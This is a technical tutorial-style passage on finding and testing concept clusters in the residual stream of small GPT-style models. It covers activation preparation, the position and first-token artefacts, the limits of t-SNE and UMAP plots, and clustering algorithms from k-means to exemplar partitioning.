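# Concept clusters in the residual stream of small GPT-style models: how to find them, measure them and judge what they show

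## Small GPT models, their internal state, and what counts as a concept cluster

A GPT-style language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each possible next piece. It keeps a list of numbers for each piece of the text, and each layer of the network adds to those numbers. This list is called the residual stream. Researchers record these lists, use an algorithm to group the ones that lie close together, and then look for what the members of each group have in common. Sometimes a person can name the shared property at once, for example when the members all come from place names or past-tense verbs. A group is a concept cluster if its members share a property that a person can state and recognise in new examples. Some researchers also look for an ontology, which is a set of categories and the relations between them, especially "is a kind of".

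Much of this work uses small models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They are far weaker than current commercial systems, but a researcher with modest resources can examine their internals, retrain them and repeat every measurement.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words or punctuation marks. A table holds one vector, called an embedding, for each token in the model's vocabulary. The residual stream starts from the token's embedding.

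Each layer then has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network usually called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head multiplies the vectors at the current and all earlier positions by a matrix, takes a weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the vector at the current position. The head computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so it can give one earlier word nearly all the weight. For example, the vector at "bank" can gain information about "river" from three words before. The MLP works on each position separately.

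Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated all this as one long sum. In a model with n layers, the vector at a given position ends up as

xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where x₀ is the embedding, aₖ is the output of attention in layer k, and mₖ is the output of the MLP in layer k. All these vectors have the same length, the model's width. If one stops the sum after layer k and writes down the total, one has an activation: the residual-stream vector at one token position after one layer. A text of 100 tokens therefore yields 100 activations per layer, or 1,200 from a model with twelve layers.

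After the last layer, the model multiplies xₙ by an output matrix U to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text. Training uses no labels for categories such as nouns, animals or cities.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so an activation mixes the token's identity, its grammatical role and traces of earlier words, among other things. An algorithm that groups activations by distance groups them by whichever of these are largest, which may not be the ones of interest. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that the stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave its predictions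 unchanged (their account sets aside the rescaling step called layer normalisation). Rotation preserves distances and angles but changes individual coordinates, which is a good reason to cluster by distance or angle rather than try to interpret single coordinates.

### The models

Most of this research uses three families of models. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on millions of web pages. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia suite specifically for research, with a public training corpus called the Pile. The smallest models come from *TinyStories*, in which Eldan and Li (2023) trained models only on short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a child of three or four would understand.

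| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 |
| Pythia-14M | 14M | 6 | 128 |
| Pythia-31M | 31M | 6 | 256 |
| Pythia-70M | 70M | 6 | 512 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 |
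| TinyStories models | about 1M to 80M | 1 to 12 | 64 to 1,024 |

The GPT-2 layer counts and widths come from the website Brain Drip. Older texts call the two smaller GPT-2 models "117M" and "345M", which OpenAI attributes to a counting error in the notes to its code (DagsHub hosts a copy). The figures for the two smallest Pythia models come from *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), which also reports that Pythia-14M has only about 1.2 million parameters outside its embedding and output tables. Those tables, which convert between tokens and vectors, hold more than nine-tenths of the model's parameters.

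GPT-2 and Pythia also arrange attention and the MLP differently within each layer. In GPT-2, the MLP takes the residual stream as input after attention has added its output. In Pythia, both take the same input and run in parallel, so Pythia has no equivalent of the intermediate state that can be recorded between them in GPT-2.

The most obvious reason to study small models is that they need less computing time and storage. Eldan and Li could train each of the models they examined most closely, which had up to about 35 million parameters, on a single GPU within 30 hours. At four bytes per number, a million activation vectors from one layer take up about half a gigabyte for Pythia-14M and 6.4 gigabytes for GPT-2 XL.

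The developers of GPT-2 released one finished checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's parameters, for each model size. Biderman and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for every Pythia model, from step 0, when the parameters are still random, to the end of training at step 143,000. The step-0 checkpoint can serve as a baseline because it has the same architecture and tokenizer as the trained model but has learned nothing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives another reason to choose Pythia. Its tokenizer and corpus are both public, so one can count how often each token occurred in training. A researcher can use these counts to check whether a supposed concept is merely a group of equally rare words.

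Researchers can also repeat the whole training run of a small model. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each Pythia size from 14M to 410M, making ten runs of each. They stopped at 410M because they lacked the computing power to go further. Each run has a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices, which here include the starting parameters and how the training text is shuffled and packed. The runs reached broadly similar accuracy, apart from two outliers at 410M, but their individual answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A cluster found in one run may therefore be missing from another that is equally accurate. For GPT-2, there are five retrained runs each of the small and medium sizes, though *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent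 Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) leaves out one seed because of a known issue with the medium model.

Small models are convenient to study, but they are also weak. On the task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Pythia-70M got between 30 and 67 per cent right, while the four larger models reached at least 92.9 per cent. If you can't find a concept in a model like that, the model may never have learned it.

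TinyStories tries to get round this by training small models on a narrower subject, children's stories, rather than by expecting less of them. GPT-4 graded how consistent each model's writing was with the beginning of a story. A TinyStories model with 8 layers and width 256 scored 8.0 out of 10, and GPT-2 small scored 4.3, though the test used children's stories, which favoured the TinyStories model. Eldan and Li also found that factual knowledge seemed to depend mainly on width, and keeping track of context mainly on depth. Models of width 64 got none of the factual prompts right. They tried only a handful of prompts, but if the pattern holds, the narrowest models are a poor place to look for an ontology.

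### Elman's tree

The idea of clustering a network's internal states is much older than GPT. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a small recurrent network, which has no attention and instead feeds its previous internal state back in with each new word. The network had 150 hidden units and a vocabulary of 29 words. It learned to predict each next word in 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Elman coded each word as a string of zeros with a single 1 in a position unique to that word, so the code for "cat" was no more similar to the code for "dog" than to the code for "eat".

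After six passes through the text, he froze the network, ran the sentences through once more and saved the hidden state at each word. He averaged the states for each of the 29 words and clustered the averages into a tree. The tree split first into nouns and verbs. The verbs divided by whether they take a direct object, and the nouns divided into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.

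Most work in the field still follows this approach, and the doubts about it remain. In a footnote, Elman reported Tony Plate's warning that the averaging was dangerous. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same category follow similar words, so the averages could fall into categories even if the network had learned nothing. Elman therefore also clustered all of the roughly 27,000 individual states and found that no occurrence of any word landed in another word's branch. This eases the concern about averaging but does not settle Plate's point, because occurrences of one word share an input and might stay together in an untrained network too. Elman did not report a comparison with an untrained network.

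In a test with an invented word, Elman replaced "man" throughout with "zog", a pattern that had never occurred in training, and ran the new sentences through the frozen network. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had held. Elman interpreted this as the network using what it had learned about word order to place a new word. But the network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so its position must have come from the words around it, which is very nearly what Plate had warned of.

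Elman wrote that the network had no information that could tie its categories to anything in the world. His sentence generator used categories such as humans, animals, food and things that break, so the tree recovered distinctions that he had put into the text. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* reports more generally that many different ways of clustering the hidden states gave similar groups, which appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the training sequences.

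### Why prediction could produce groups

One reason to expect next-token training to produce clusters comes from the smallest possible transformer, which has no layers and goes straight from a token's embedding to the output scores. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model can at best approximate how often each token follows each other token. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 numbers for each, so it cannot store a separate list of 50,257 likelihoods for every token. Giving similar vectors to tokens with similar successors is one way to approximate those likelihoods with fewer numbers.

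In a deeper model the same reasoning applies to whole contexts. Suppose two contexts have exactly the same distribution of next tokens, and the model predicts both correctly. Let x and x′ be their final vectors, after the last normalisation. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the scores Ux and Ux′ can differ only by such a constant. U has tens of thousands of rows and, in these models, at most 2,048 columns, so x and x′ can hardly differ. This constraint doesn't apply in the middle layers. Two inputs with similar continuations can share a representation there, which would often be efficient, but the model may equally well keep them apart and bring them together later.

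Keeping them apart is also useful, because later positions draw on the vector at the current one through attention, so that vector has to carry more than the next prediction needs. Elman noted that his network's hidden state likewise had to encode the present word and serve as memory for processing later ones. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network of Elman's type on strings from a simple artificial grammar and found that its clusters encoded information about the whole path so far, to the extent that it mattered for prediction.

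The argument implies, though, that inputs with similar continuations will be grouped together, and such groups are only sometimes concepts. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites but fit into nearly the same sentences, while "doctor" and "hospital" belong to one subject but are used quite differently. Training purely on prediction should therefore favor grouping "hot" with "cold" more than "doctor" with "hospital", even if a person would group the words differently.

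### Three things that people call concept clusters

The most direct kind of cluster is a group of activations, each recorded for one token in one context after one layer. Such a group can show that the model is in similar states on these occasions, but not which part of the state makes them similar. For example, a cluster full of animal words may have formed because of the words' position in the sentence. Most clustering methods also put each activation into exactly one group, even though the activation is a sum of many components. "Paris" at the start of a question about food is a city, a capital and the first word of a question, so its activation could belong in several groups.

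Clustering feature directions deals with this by first splitting each activation into parts. The researcher uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and then clusters the dictionary's directions. One activation can now involve several clusters. Depending on the measure, a cluster can show that some directions point the same way or that they tend to be active together. But the dictionary also comes from training, so any structure among its directions may belong to the autoencoder rather than to the language model.

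A third use of the term refers to themes that recur in a model's answers over many prompts, sometimes arranged in what looks like a system of categories, rather than to groups of vectors. These themes are evidence about what the model writes under those prompts. They are not evidence about the residual stream, because quite different internal states can lead to the same sentence, and the prompts or the training text may have supplied the themes. Claims that a small model has its own ontology sometimes rest on outputs alone, and they need separate evidence from the model's internal state before they bear on this field.

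### The questions, in order

Suppose a researcher clusters activations from GPT-2 small and finds one cluster made up of activations for the names of weekdays. The cluster must pass several tests before anyone can say that the model has a concept of weekdays.

1. Is there a group at all? A clustering algorithm told to find 50 clusters will return 50, even from random points.
2. Is the group coherent? Its members may be close in space, they may match a category that people already use, or a judge who reads the examples may see what they share. These are separate measurements and they can disagree.
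3. Does the coherence exceed chance? Weekday names in English all end in "day", and an untrained network might group them for some equally shallow reason.
4. Does the group return when the researcher changes the seed, the sample of text or the training run?
5. Does the model use it? This takes an intervention: change the activation during a run, for instance by moving it towards the centre of the weekday cluster, and see whether the predictions change as they should.
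6. Is it a concept? A group could pass every earlier test and still amount to "words that often come after *on*". A concept of weekdays ought to hold up in unfamiliar sentences and stand in the right relations to others, so that Tuesday is a kind of day and comes after Monday.

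## Choosing and preparing the activations

Before clustering, a researcher has to decide which text to run through the model, which layer and tokens to record, how many activations to keep and how to rescale them. These decisions can determine the clusters. For example, raw GPT-2 activations can easily cluster by each token's position in the input, regardless of its meaning.

### Text, layer and sample

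The text should resemble the model's training data, since a TinyStories model that reads legal contracts will be in states that its training did little to shape. It should also come from many documents. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation h at a given layer into four parts:

h = μ + pos + ctx + rest

Here μ is the mean of all activations at that layer, pos is the average departure from μ at that position in the input, ctx is the average departure from μ within that input sequence, and the rest is what remains. In GPT-2 the ctx parts fell into clear groups by document or topic. Their average cosine similarity was 0.44 within a group and 0.10 between groups. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and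 −1 if they are opposite. Every activation from a sequence contains that sequence's ctx part, so a sample from twenty documents may yield twenty clusters, one per document. Taking a few tokens from each of several thousand documents makes this much less likely. It's also easy to check afterwards how many documents each cluster's activations come from.

Occurrences of the same word can cluster together at any layer, but a few coordinates can hide their similarity in the higher layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between activations of the same word in different contexts. It fell in higher layers and, after a correction for the similarity of random words, was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. This result suggests that early layers would give clusters of identical words and late layers clusters of similar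 contexts. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) repeated the measurement without the five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity, and found that occurrences of the same word stayed similar in every layer.

One should cluster each layer separately. Song and Zhong found that the average length of GPT-2's activations grows more than a hundredfold from the first layer to the last, so clustering activations pooled across layers would mostly group them by layer.

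The right number of activations depends on the rarest group of interest. Ethayarajh used only 1,000 random words to estimate how similar activations are on average, but finding a rare category takes far more. If weekday names make up one token in 5,000, a sample of 100,000 activations contains about 20 of them, or three for each day, which is too few for most algorithms to form a cluster. Another approach is to keep sampling until a batch produces no new cluster. Rumbelow (2026) did this in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, with batches of up to 16,384 activations.

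Very frequent tokens cause the opposite problem. Many clustering algorithms minimise the total distance between activations and the centres of their clusters, so a token with a thousand occurrences counts a thousand times as much as a token with one. Ethayarajh also found that words like "the", "of" and "to" have some of the most varied activations, which makes them even likelier to take up many clusters. Limiting each token to, say, 50 occurrences leaves more clusters for rarer words, but cluster sizes then no longer show how often the model is in each state, and the mean activation changes too. A cautious researcher would run the clustering with and without the limit and see which clusters appear in each run.

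### The first token and the position signal

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a handful of coordinates in language models take enormous values, which they roughly define as magnitudes above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. In GPT-2, these values occur only at the first token of the input. They appear in the early layers, stay roughly constant through the middle ones and disappear in the last.

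In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced these values to position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. They passed the vector for position 1, without a token embedding, through the first layer's MLP and added the output to the vector. Coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of the result were more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The first token therefore gets these values whatever word it is, even if the input begins in the middle of a document. Pythia has the same problem. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a coordinate value of 17,536 at the first token in Pythia-410M.

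The first tokens of different sequences form a cluster that scores very well on any measure of compactness, even though the words are unrelated. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine similarity above 0.99 between two first tokens, against 0.623 between two tokens from elsewhere in the input. Leaving the first token of every sequence out of the sample prevents this. This has to happen before computing any averages, because if one activation in 128 has a coordinate of 17,536, it shifts the mean of that coordinate by 137.

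One should remove these values only from the recorded copies, because the running model needs them. When Sun and colleagues set four such values to zero during a run of LLaMA2-7B, a much larger model, its predictions collapsed. Setting them to their averages instead did almost no harm, which suggests that they carry almost no information about the particular text.

Later positions differ from one another more gradually. Song and Zhong found that the position parts of GPT-2's activations occupy only about 11 of the 768 dimensions and trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, from the start of the input to the end. They measured the size of the position part by dividing its strength along its strongest direction by the same quantity for the centred activations. The ratio averaged 0.84 across layers. Tokens at neighbouring positions therefore lie close together whatever they mean, and clusters may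 cover successive stretches of the input, such as positions 2 to 15 and 16 to 40. The ratio was only 0.3 in BLOOM and at most 0.21 in Llama 2, both larger models that do not add a position vector to the embedding. Pythia doesn't add one either, so the effect may be weaker in Pythia too.

The simplest correction is to subtract from each activation the average for its position, computed over many sequences. In GPT-2 the pos and ctx parts are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.05, so this should remove little information about the topic. The correction works best if the sequences start at random points in their documents. Otherwise titles and opening sentences always come first, and the subtraction removes part of what they have in common. Listing the positions of each cluster's members is still worthwhile after the correction.

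### The shared offset and the dominant dimensions

Activations in GPT-2 small are anisotropic, meaning that they favour some directions over others. Ethayarajh found that the average cosine between two random activations is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. It would be about 0 if activations pointed in all directions equally. A cosine of 0.9 between two activations of "Monday" would mean very little in the last layer, since two unrelated words might score as high. Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting each layer's average for random pairs from every similarity measured there.

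Timkey and van Schijndel asked how much each coordinate contributes to this. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates,

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

so one can average each term over many random pairs. They used 500,000 pairs from 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia, and found that three of GPT-2's 768 coordinates supplied most of the total in nearly every layer. Then they removed those three and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. They did the same for Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, after removing the three coordinates with the highest variance. In the table, r² is the share of the variation in the original measure that one can still predict. A value near 1 means that the three coordinates made little difference.

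| Layer of GPT-2 small | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from top three coordinates | r² for cosine without top three | r² for Euclidean distance without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 0.48 | 16% | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 70% | 0.849 | 0.257 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 74% | 0.684 | 0.090 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 71% | 0.490 | 0.002 |
| 11 | 0.64 | 81% | 0.352 | 0.974 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 97% | 0.232 | 0.333 |

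In layer 9, three of the 768 coordinates in effect determined Euclidean distance. Clusters from such a layer would reflect whatever those three encode. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this was often position 0 or the full stop. First tokens may explain part of the effect. The study used sequences of 128 tokens, so about 1.6 per cent of random pairs would include a first token, and those pairs could account for most of the variation in distance. This can't be the whole explanation in the last layer, where three coordinates still dominate even though GPT-2's massive activations are gone.

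The dominant coordinates matter much less to GPT-2's predictions than to the usual measures of distance. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the final layer, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. So two activations can be far apart by those measures and still lead to nearly the same output.

### Centring, scaling and choosing a distance

Centring means subtracting the mean activation μ from every activation. Suppose that a large sample has the mean (10, 0, 0) and contains these three activations:

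a = (10, 1, 0), b = (10, 0, 1), c = (10, −1, 0)

The vectors a = (10, 1, 0), b = (10, 0, 1) and c = (10, −1, 0) each have length √101. The cosine of a and b is 100/101, or 0.990, and the cosine of a and c is 99/101, or 0.980, so all three look nearly identical. Subtracting their shared component, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 0). The cosine of a and b is now 0 and that of a and c is −1, so a and b are unrelated and a and c are opposites. Before the subtraction, the two cosines differed by only 0.01.

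Euclidean distance doesn't have this problem, because subtracting the same vector from two points leaves the distance between them unchanged. The distance from a to b is √2 and from a to c is 2, both before and after centring. But Euclidean distance depends on length, so two activations that point the same way but differ in length can be further apart than two short ones that point in different directions.

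A common way to remove differences in length is to centre each activation x and then scale it to length 1:

x′ = (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖

For two vectors u and v of length 1, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v). Euclidean distance and cosine similarity then put all pairs in the same order of closeness, so the choice between them matters much less. Rumbelow prepares activations this way, assuming that a model encodes features as directions, and notes that other distances would give different clusters. A drawback of scaling is that an activation very close to the mean gets as much weight as any other, even though its direction is mostly noise.

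Centring removes the shared offset but does not change each coordinate's variance. Standardising also divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates vary equally. Timkey and van Schijndel compared these methods on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the last layer of GPT-2, where a few coordinates still varied far more than the rest. Standardising improved the match with human ratings in every layer of GPT-2, and the late layers then did about as well as the middle ones. This is good evidence for standardising, but they averaged each word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, and individual activations may behave differently.

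Standardising can also do damage by enlarging coordinates that hardly vary, some of which may contain only noise. The result also depends on the axes, so rotating the space first changes it, whereas centring and scaling to unit length give the same angles after any rotation. If first tokens are still in the sample, they inflate the standard deviations of the few coordinates where their values are extreme, and dividing by these standard deviations shrinks the differences among all other tokens in those coordinates to almost nothing.

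Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first 50 components, for instance, turns a 768-number activation into 50 numbers, which makes clustering faster and discards many directions with little variance. But a distinction that concerns only a few tokens may contribute very little variance, so this step may discard it too. The position signal is probably strong enough to survive. It is therefore better to deal with first tokens, position and dominant coordinates before PCA than to rely on PCA to remove them.

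Some researchers instead use PCA to remove the top few components, because they suspect that these contain the distortions. Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top seven, which generally helped, but in the last layer of GPT-2 they found no significant improvement however many components they removed.

### Why a two-dimensional plot is not evidence of groups

Papers often show activations as coloured islands on a plane, usually drawn with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE converts the distances from each point to the others into probabilities that they are its neighbours. It sets the distance scale separately for each point, so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then moves the points on the plane until their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to a set number of its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked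 points together on the plane and pushes others apart.

Both methods are designed to keep neighbours together, but neither preserves distances in general. A dense group and a sparse one may appear the same size, and the width of a gap between islands is a poor guide to their distance in the original space. With a small neighbour setting, points from a single smooth cloud can split into islands. Clustering the plotted coordinates and colouring the points by cluster adds no evidence that the islands exist in the activations, because the clustering uses the same distorted coordinates as the plot.

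One check is to draw random points from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the activations and plot them with the same settings. If these points also form islands, the islands in the original plot do not show separate groups. A PCA plot is safer in one respect, because projection can shrink distances but never increase them. A gap in the plot is therefore also a gap in the full space. However, that gap may only separate first tokens from everything else, and groups that overlap in the plot may be far apart in a direction it leaves out.

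### What to report

For someone else to repeat the work, a report must state:

- the model, checkpoint and tokenizer;
- the corpus, the number of documents, the length of the sequences and where in a document they start;
- the layer, and whether the vectors come from before or after any normalisation;
- which positions the sample includes, and whether it leaves out the first token;
- the number of activations, the limit per document and per token, and the sampling seed;
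- every preparation step in order, with the sample used to compute means, standard deviations and PCA components;
- the number of PCA components and the share of variance they retain;
- the distance measure;
- for any t-SNE or UMAP plot, its settings and seed, and whether the clustering used the original vectors or the plotted points.

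## Grouping the activations directly

The simplest way to look for concepts in the prepared activations is to run a clustering algorithm on them. Algorithms differ in ways that affect which clusters they find. Some need the number of clusters in advance, some put every activation into a cluster whether it fits or not, and some run out of memory at a few hundred thousand activations.

### K-means

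K-means looks for K centroids (cluster means) that make the following total as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is an activation and c(xᵢ) is the centroid of its cluster. The researcher chooses K and a set of starting centroids. The algorithm assigns every activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its members, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

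Six points in a plane are enough to follow this by hand: A(0,0), B(0,1), C(1,0), D(4,4), E(4,5) and F(5,4). With K = 2 and starting centroids at A and B, the first pass gives {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}, because C is closer to A while D, E and F are closer to B. The centroids move to (0.5, 0) and (3.25, 3.5). B is now 1.1 from the first centroid and 4.1 from the second, so it joins the first cluster, and the second pass gives {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}. J falls from 24.25 to 2.67. A third pass changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

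Neither step can increase J, so k-means always stops, but it can stop at a bad answer. For example, suppose the points are the corners of a wide rectangle, (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1), and the starting centroids are the two corners on the left. K-means groups the bottom corners together and the top corners together, and the centroids move to (2,0) and (2,1). It then stops because each point is already closest to its own centroid. J is 16, but grouping the left corners together and the right corners together would give 1. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

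Each pass compares N activations with K centroids, so the total running time is proportional to the product of N, K, the model's width and the number of passes. Memory use is modest because the algorithm only has to store the activations and the centroids.

Because J penalises squared distance, k-means favours compact, roughly round clusters and may split a long or widely spread group. It also assigns every point to a cluster, even an outlier. Suppose we add G(10,0), which is far from all the other points. G joins D, E and F and moves their centroid from (4.3, 4.3) to (5.75, 3.25), outside triangle DEF.

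### Ward's criterion and the clusters in BERT

Agglomerative clustering starts with every activation as a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time. Under Ward's criterion, it always picks the pair whose merger increases J the least. For clusters a and b with nₐ and n_b members and centroids cₐ and c_b, the increase is

Δ(a, b) = nₐn_b / (nₐ + n_b) · ‖cₐ − c_b‖²

In the six-point example, Ward clustering first merges A with B and D with E, and each merger raises the sum of squared distances to the cluster means by 0.5. Then C joins the first pair and F the second, adding 0.83 each. The only merger left would add 48, and this jump shows that the two triangles are separate groups. The mergers form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives any number of clusters without rerunning the algorithm. Ward clustering needs no random start, but it never undoes a merger, so an early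 mistake stays in the tree.

The main drawback is that it needs the distance between every pair of activations. Twice as many activations take four times the memory.

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, put the memory requirement at about 400 GB for 200,000 activations. BERT has 12 layers and is about as wide as GPT-2 small, but it isn't GPT-style because it reads a sentence in both directions and learns by filling in missing words. They ran 250,000 news sentences through it and cut the five million tokens to about 210,000 by dropping function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. Then they cut the Ward tree for each layer into 1,000 clusters.

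Three annotators looked at 279 of the final layer's clusters, with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87.1 per cent) meaningful. They also found that 142 of 187 clusters formed a larger meaningful group when combined with their neighbour in the tree. In one pair of neighbours, both clusters contained decimal numbers, but one held percentages and the other sums of money, so BERT had separated similar-looking words according to what they referred to.

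The 87 per cent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a cluster counted as meaningful if its members shared any linguistic property. A cluster of words that begin with "anti" would have qualified. The sample also left out the most common words in English. Still, the study showed that people could name most clusters without deciding beforehand what to look for, and several later methods build on its procedure.

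### Clustering more activations

Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, asked whether a cheaper algorithm would do as well. They compared Ward clustering and k-means with a two-stage method. Its first stage, leader clustering, goes through the activations once and groups those within a set distance of an earlier one. Ward clustering then works on the averages of these groups. All three methods produced 600 clusters per layer. In one experiment they had up to 500 GB of memory:

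| Method | Activations clustered | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward | 245,000 | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leader, then Ward | 906,000 | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 9.0 hours | 13.6 GB |

On the same 245,000 activations, 60.2 per cent of k-means clusters consisted almost entirely of words with one part of speech, against 47.8 per cent of Ward clusters. The k-means figure rose to 68.3 per cent with all 906,000 activations. Hawasly and colleagues noticed that Ward clustering produced more small clusters and a longer tail of very large ones, and suggested that it is more sensitive to outliers. However, they had first fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, so that they would know what the clusters ought to be. K-means may not have the same advantage in a model trained only to predict text.

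They also tried k-means on Llama-2-7B, which is GPT-style but several times larger than the small models. In layer 20, 27.5 per cent of the clusters matched a part of speech, and together these clusters covered 55.6 per cent of the parts of speech in the tag set. When the researchers dropped words with fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 occurrences, which halved the data, coverage fell to 28.9 per cent. They took this as a sign that more data gives better clusters, but part of the drop may come from the filter removing very common words such as "the" and "of", because some parts of speech contain little else. Capping the number of occurrences per word is safer than excluding frequent words.

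For a small model, k-means on a million activations is easy because they occupy about 3 GB at GPT-2 small's width. To get a tree as well, one can run k-means with a few thousand centroids and then apply Ward clustering to the centroids, since the distances between 5,000 centroids take up about 0.2 GB.

### HDBSCAN

K-means and Ward clustering put every activation somewhere, including the ones that belong nowhere. HDBSCAN, short for hierarchical density-based spatial clustering of applications with noise, looks for dense regions with emptier space around them and leaves the other points unassigned. The researcher sets a minimum cluster size and a number of neighbours k. The algorithm then takes these steps:

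1. For each point, it finds the core distance, which is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. In sparse regions this is large.
2. It sets the separation of two points to the largest of three numbers: the distance between them and their two core distances.
3. It links all the points into a single tree with the smallest possible total separation.
4. It cuts the links from longest to shortest, so that the tree falls apart. Points that break off in pieces below the minimum size drop out.
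5. Among the pieces that remain, it selects a set that don't overlap and that together persist longest as the cutting goes on. Persistence here means the range of 1/separation over which a piece survives, summed over its points.

In the earlier example of six points and the distant G, with k = 2 and a minimum cluster size of 3, the longest link (7.2) attaches G, so G drops out first. The next longest (5) joins the two triangles. After that link is cut, each triangle holds together until the separation falls to 1.41. HDBSCAN therefore returns {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} and leaves G unassigned, without needing the number of clusters in advance.

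HDBSCAN works less well in hundreds of dimensions. Distances between points tend to become similar, so dense and sparse regions are harder to tell apart, and HDBSCAN may leave most activations unassigned or put nearly all of them in one cluster. The shortcuts that make it fast in a few dimensions also stop working, so its running time grows roughly with the square of N. Reducing the dimensions first can help, but UMAP may create clusters that HDBSCAN then finds. Any result should include the share of activations left unassigned, because clusters that look excellent but hold only a tenth of the data are little evidence about the rest. Hawasly and colleagues did not include HDBSCAN in their comparison, so their results don't show how well it would work on activations.

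### Exemplar partitioning

Leader clustering can also be used on its own, as in Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning, which sets a distance threshold instead of a number of clusters. After centring and scaling the activations as described earlier, the method measures the cosine distances between pairs of activations in each batch of a calibration sample. The threshold θₚ is the p-th percentile of these distances, averaged over the batches. With p = 1, two activations count as close only if about 99 per cent of pairs are further apart.

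The main pass then goes through the activations one at a time. If an activation is within θₚ of an existing exemplar, it joins the nearest one. Otherwise it becomes a new exemplar. Exemplars never move, and each region consists of everything nearer to its exemplar than to any other. Rumbelow also tried running averages, but they drifted towards the overall mean, often producing a few enormous regions that contained most of the activations. Fixed exemplars also have the advantage of being real activations from known pieces of text, whereas an average may be a vector that the model never produces.

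The stream stops when a full batch, usually of 16,384 activations, produces no new exemplar. The number of regions at that point depends heavily on the threshold:

| Percentile p | Regions in Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Activations used | Regions in Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 20 | Activations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | – | 18,674 | 11.9 million |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15.1 million | 5,796 | 3.6 million |
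| 2 | 5,129 | 5.0 million | 2,037 | 1.6 million |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1.0 million | 686 | 0.57 million |
| 8 | 325 | 0.48 million | 226 | 0.29 million |
| 10 | 203 | 0.34 million | – | – |

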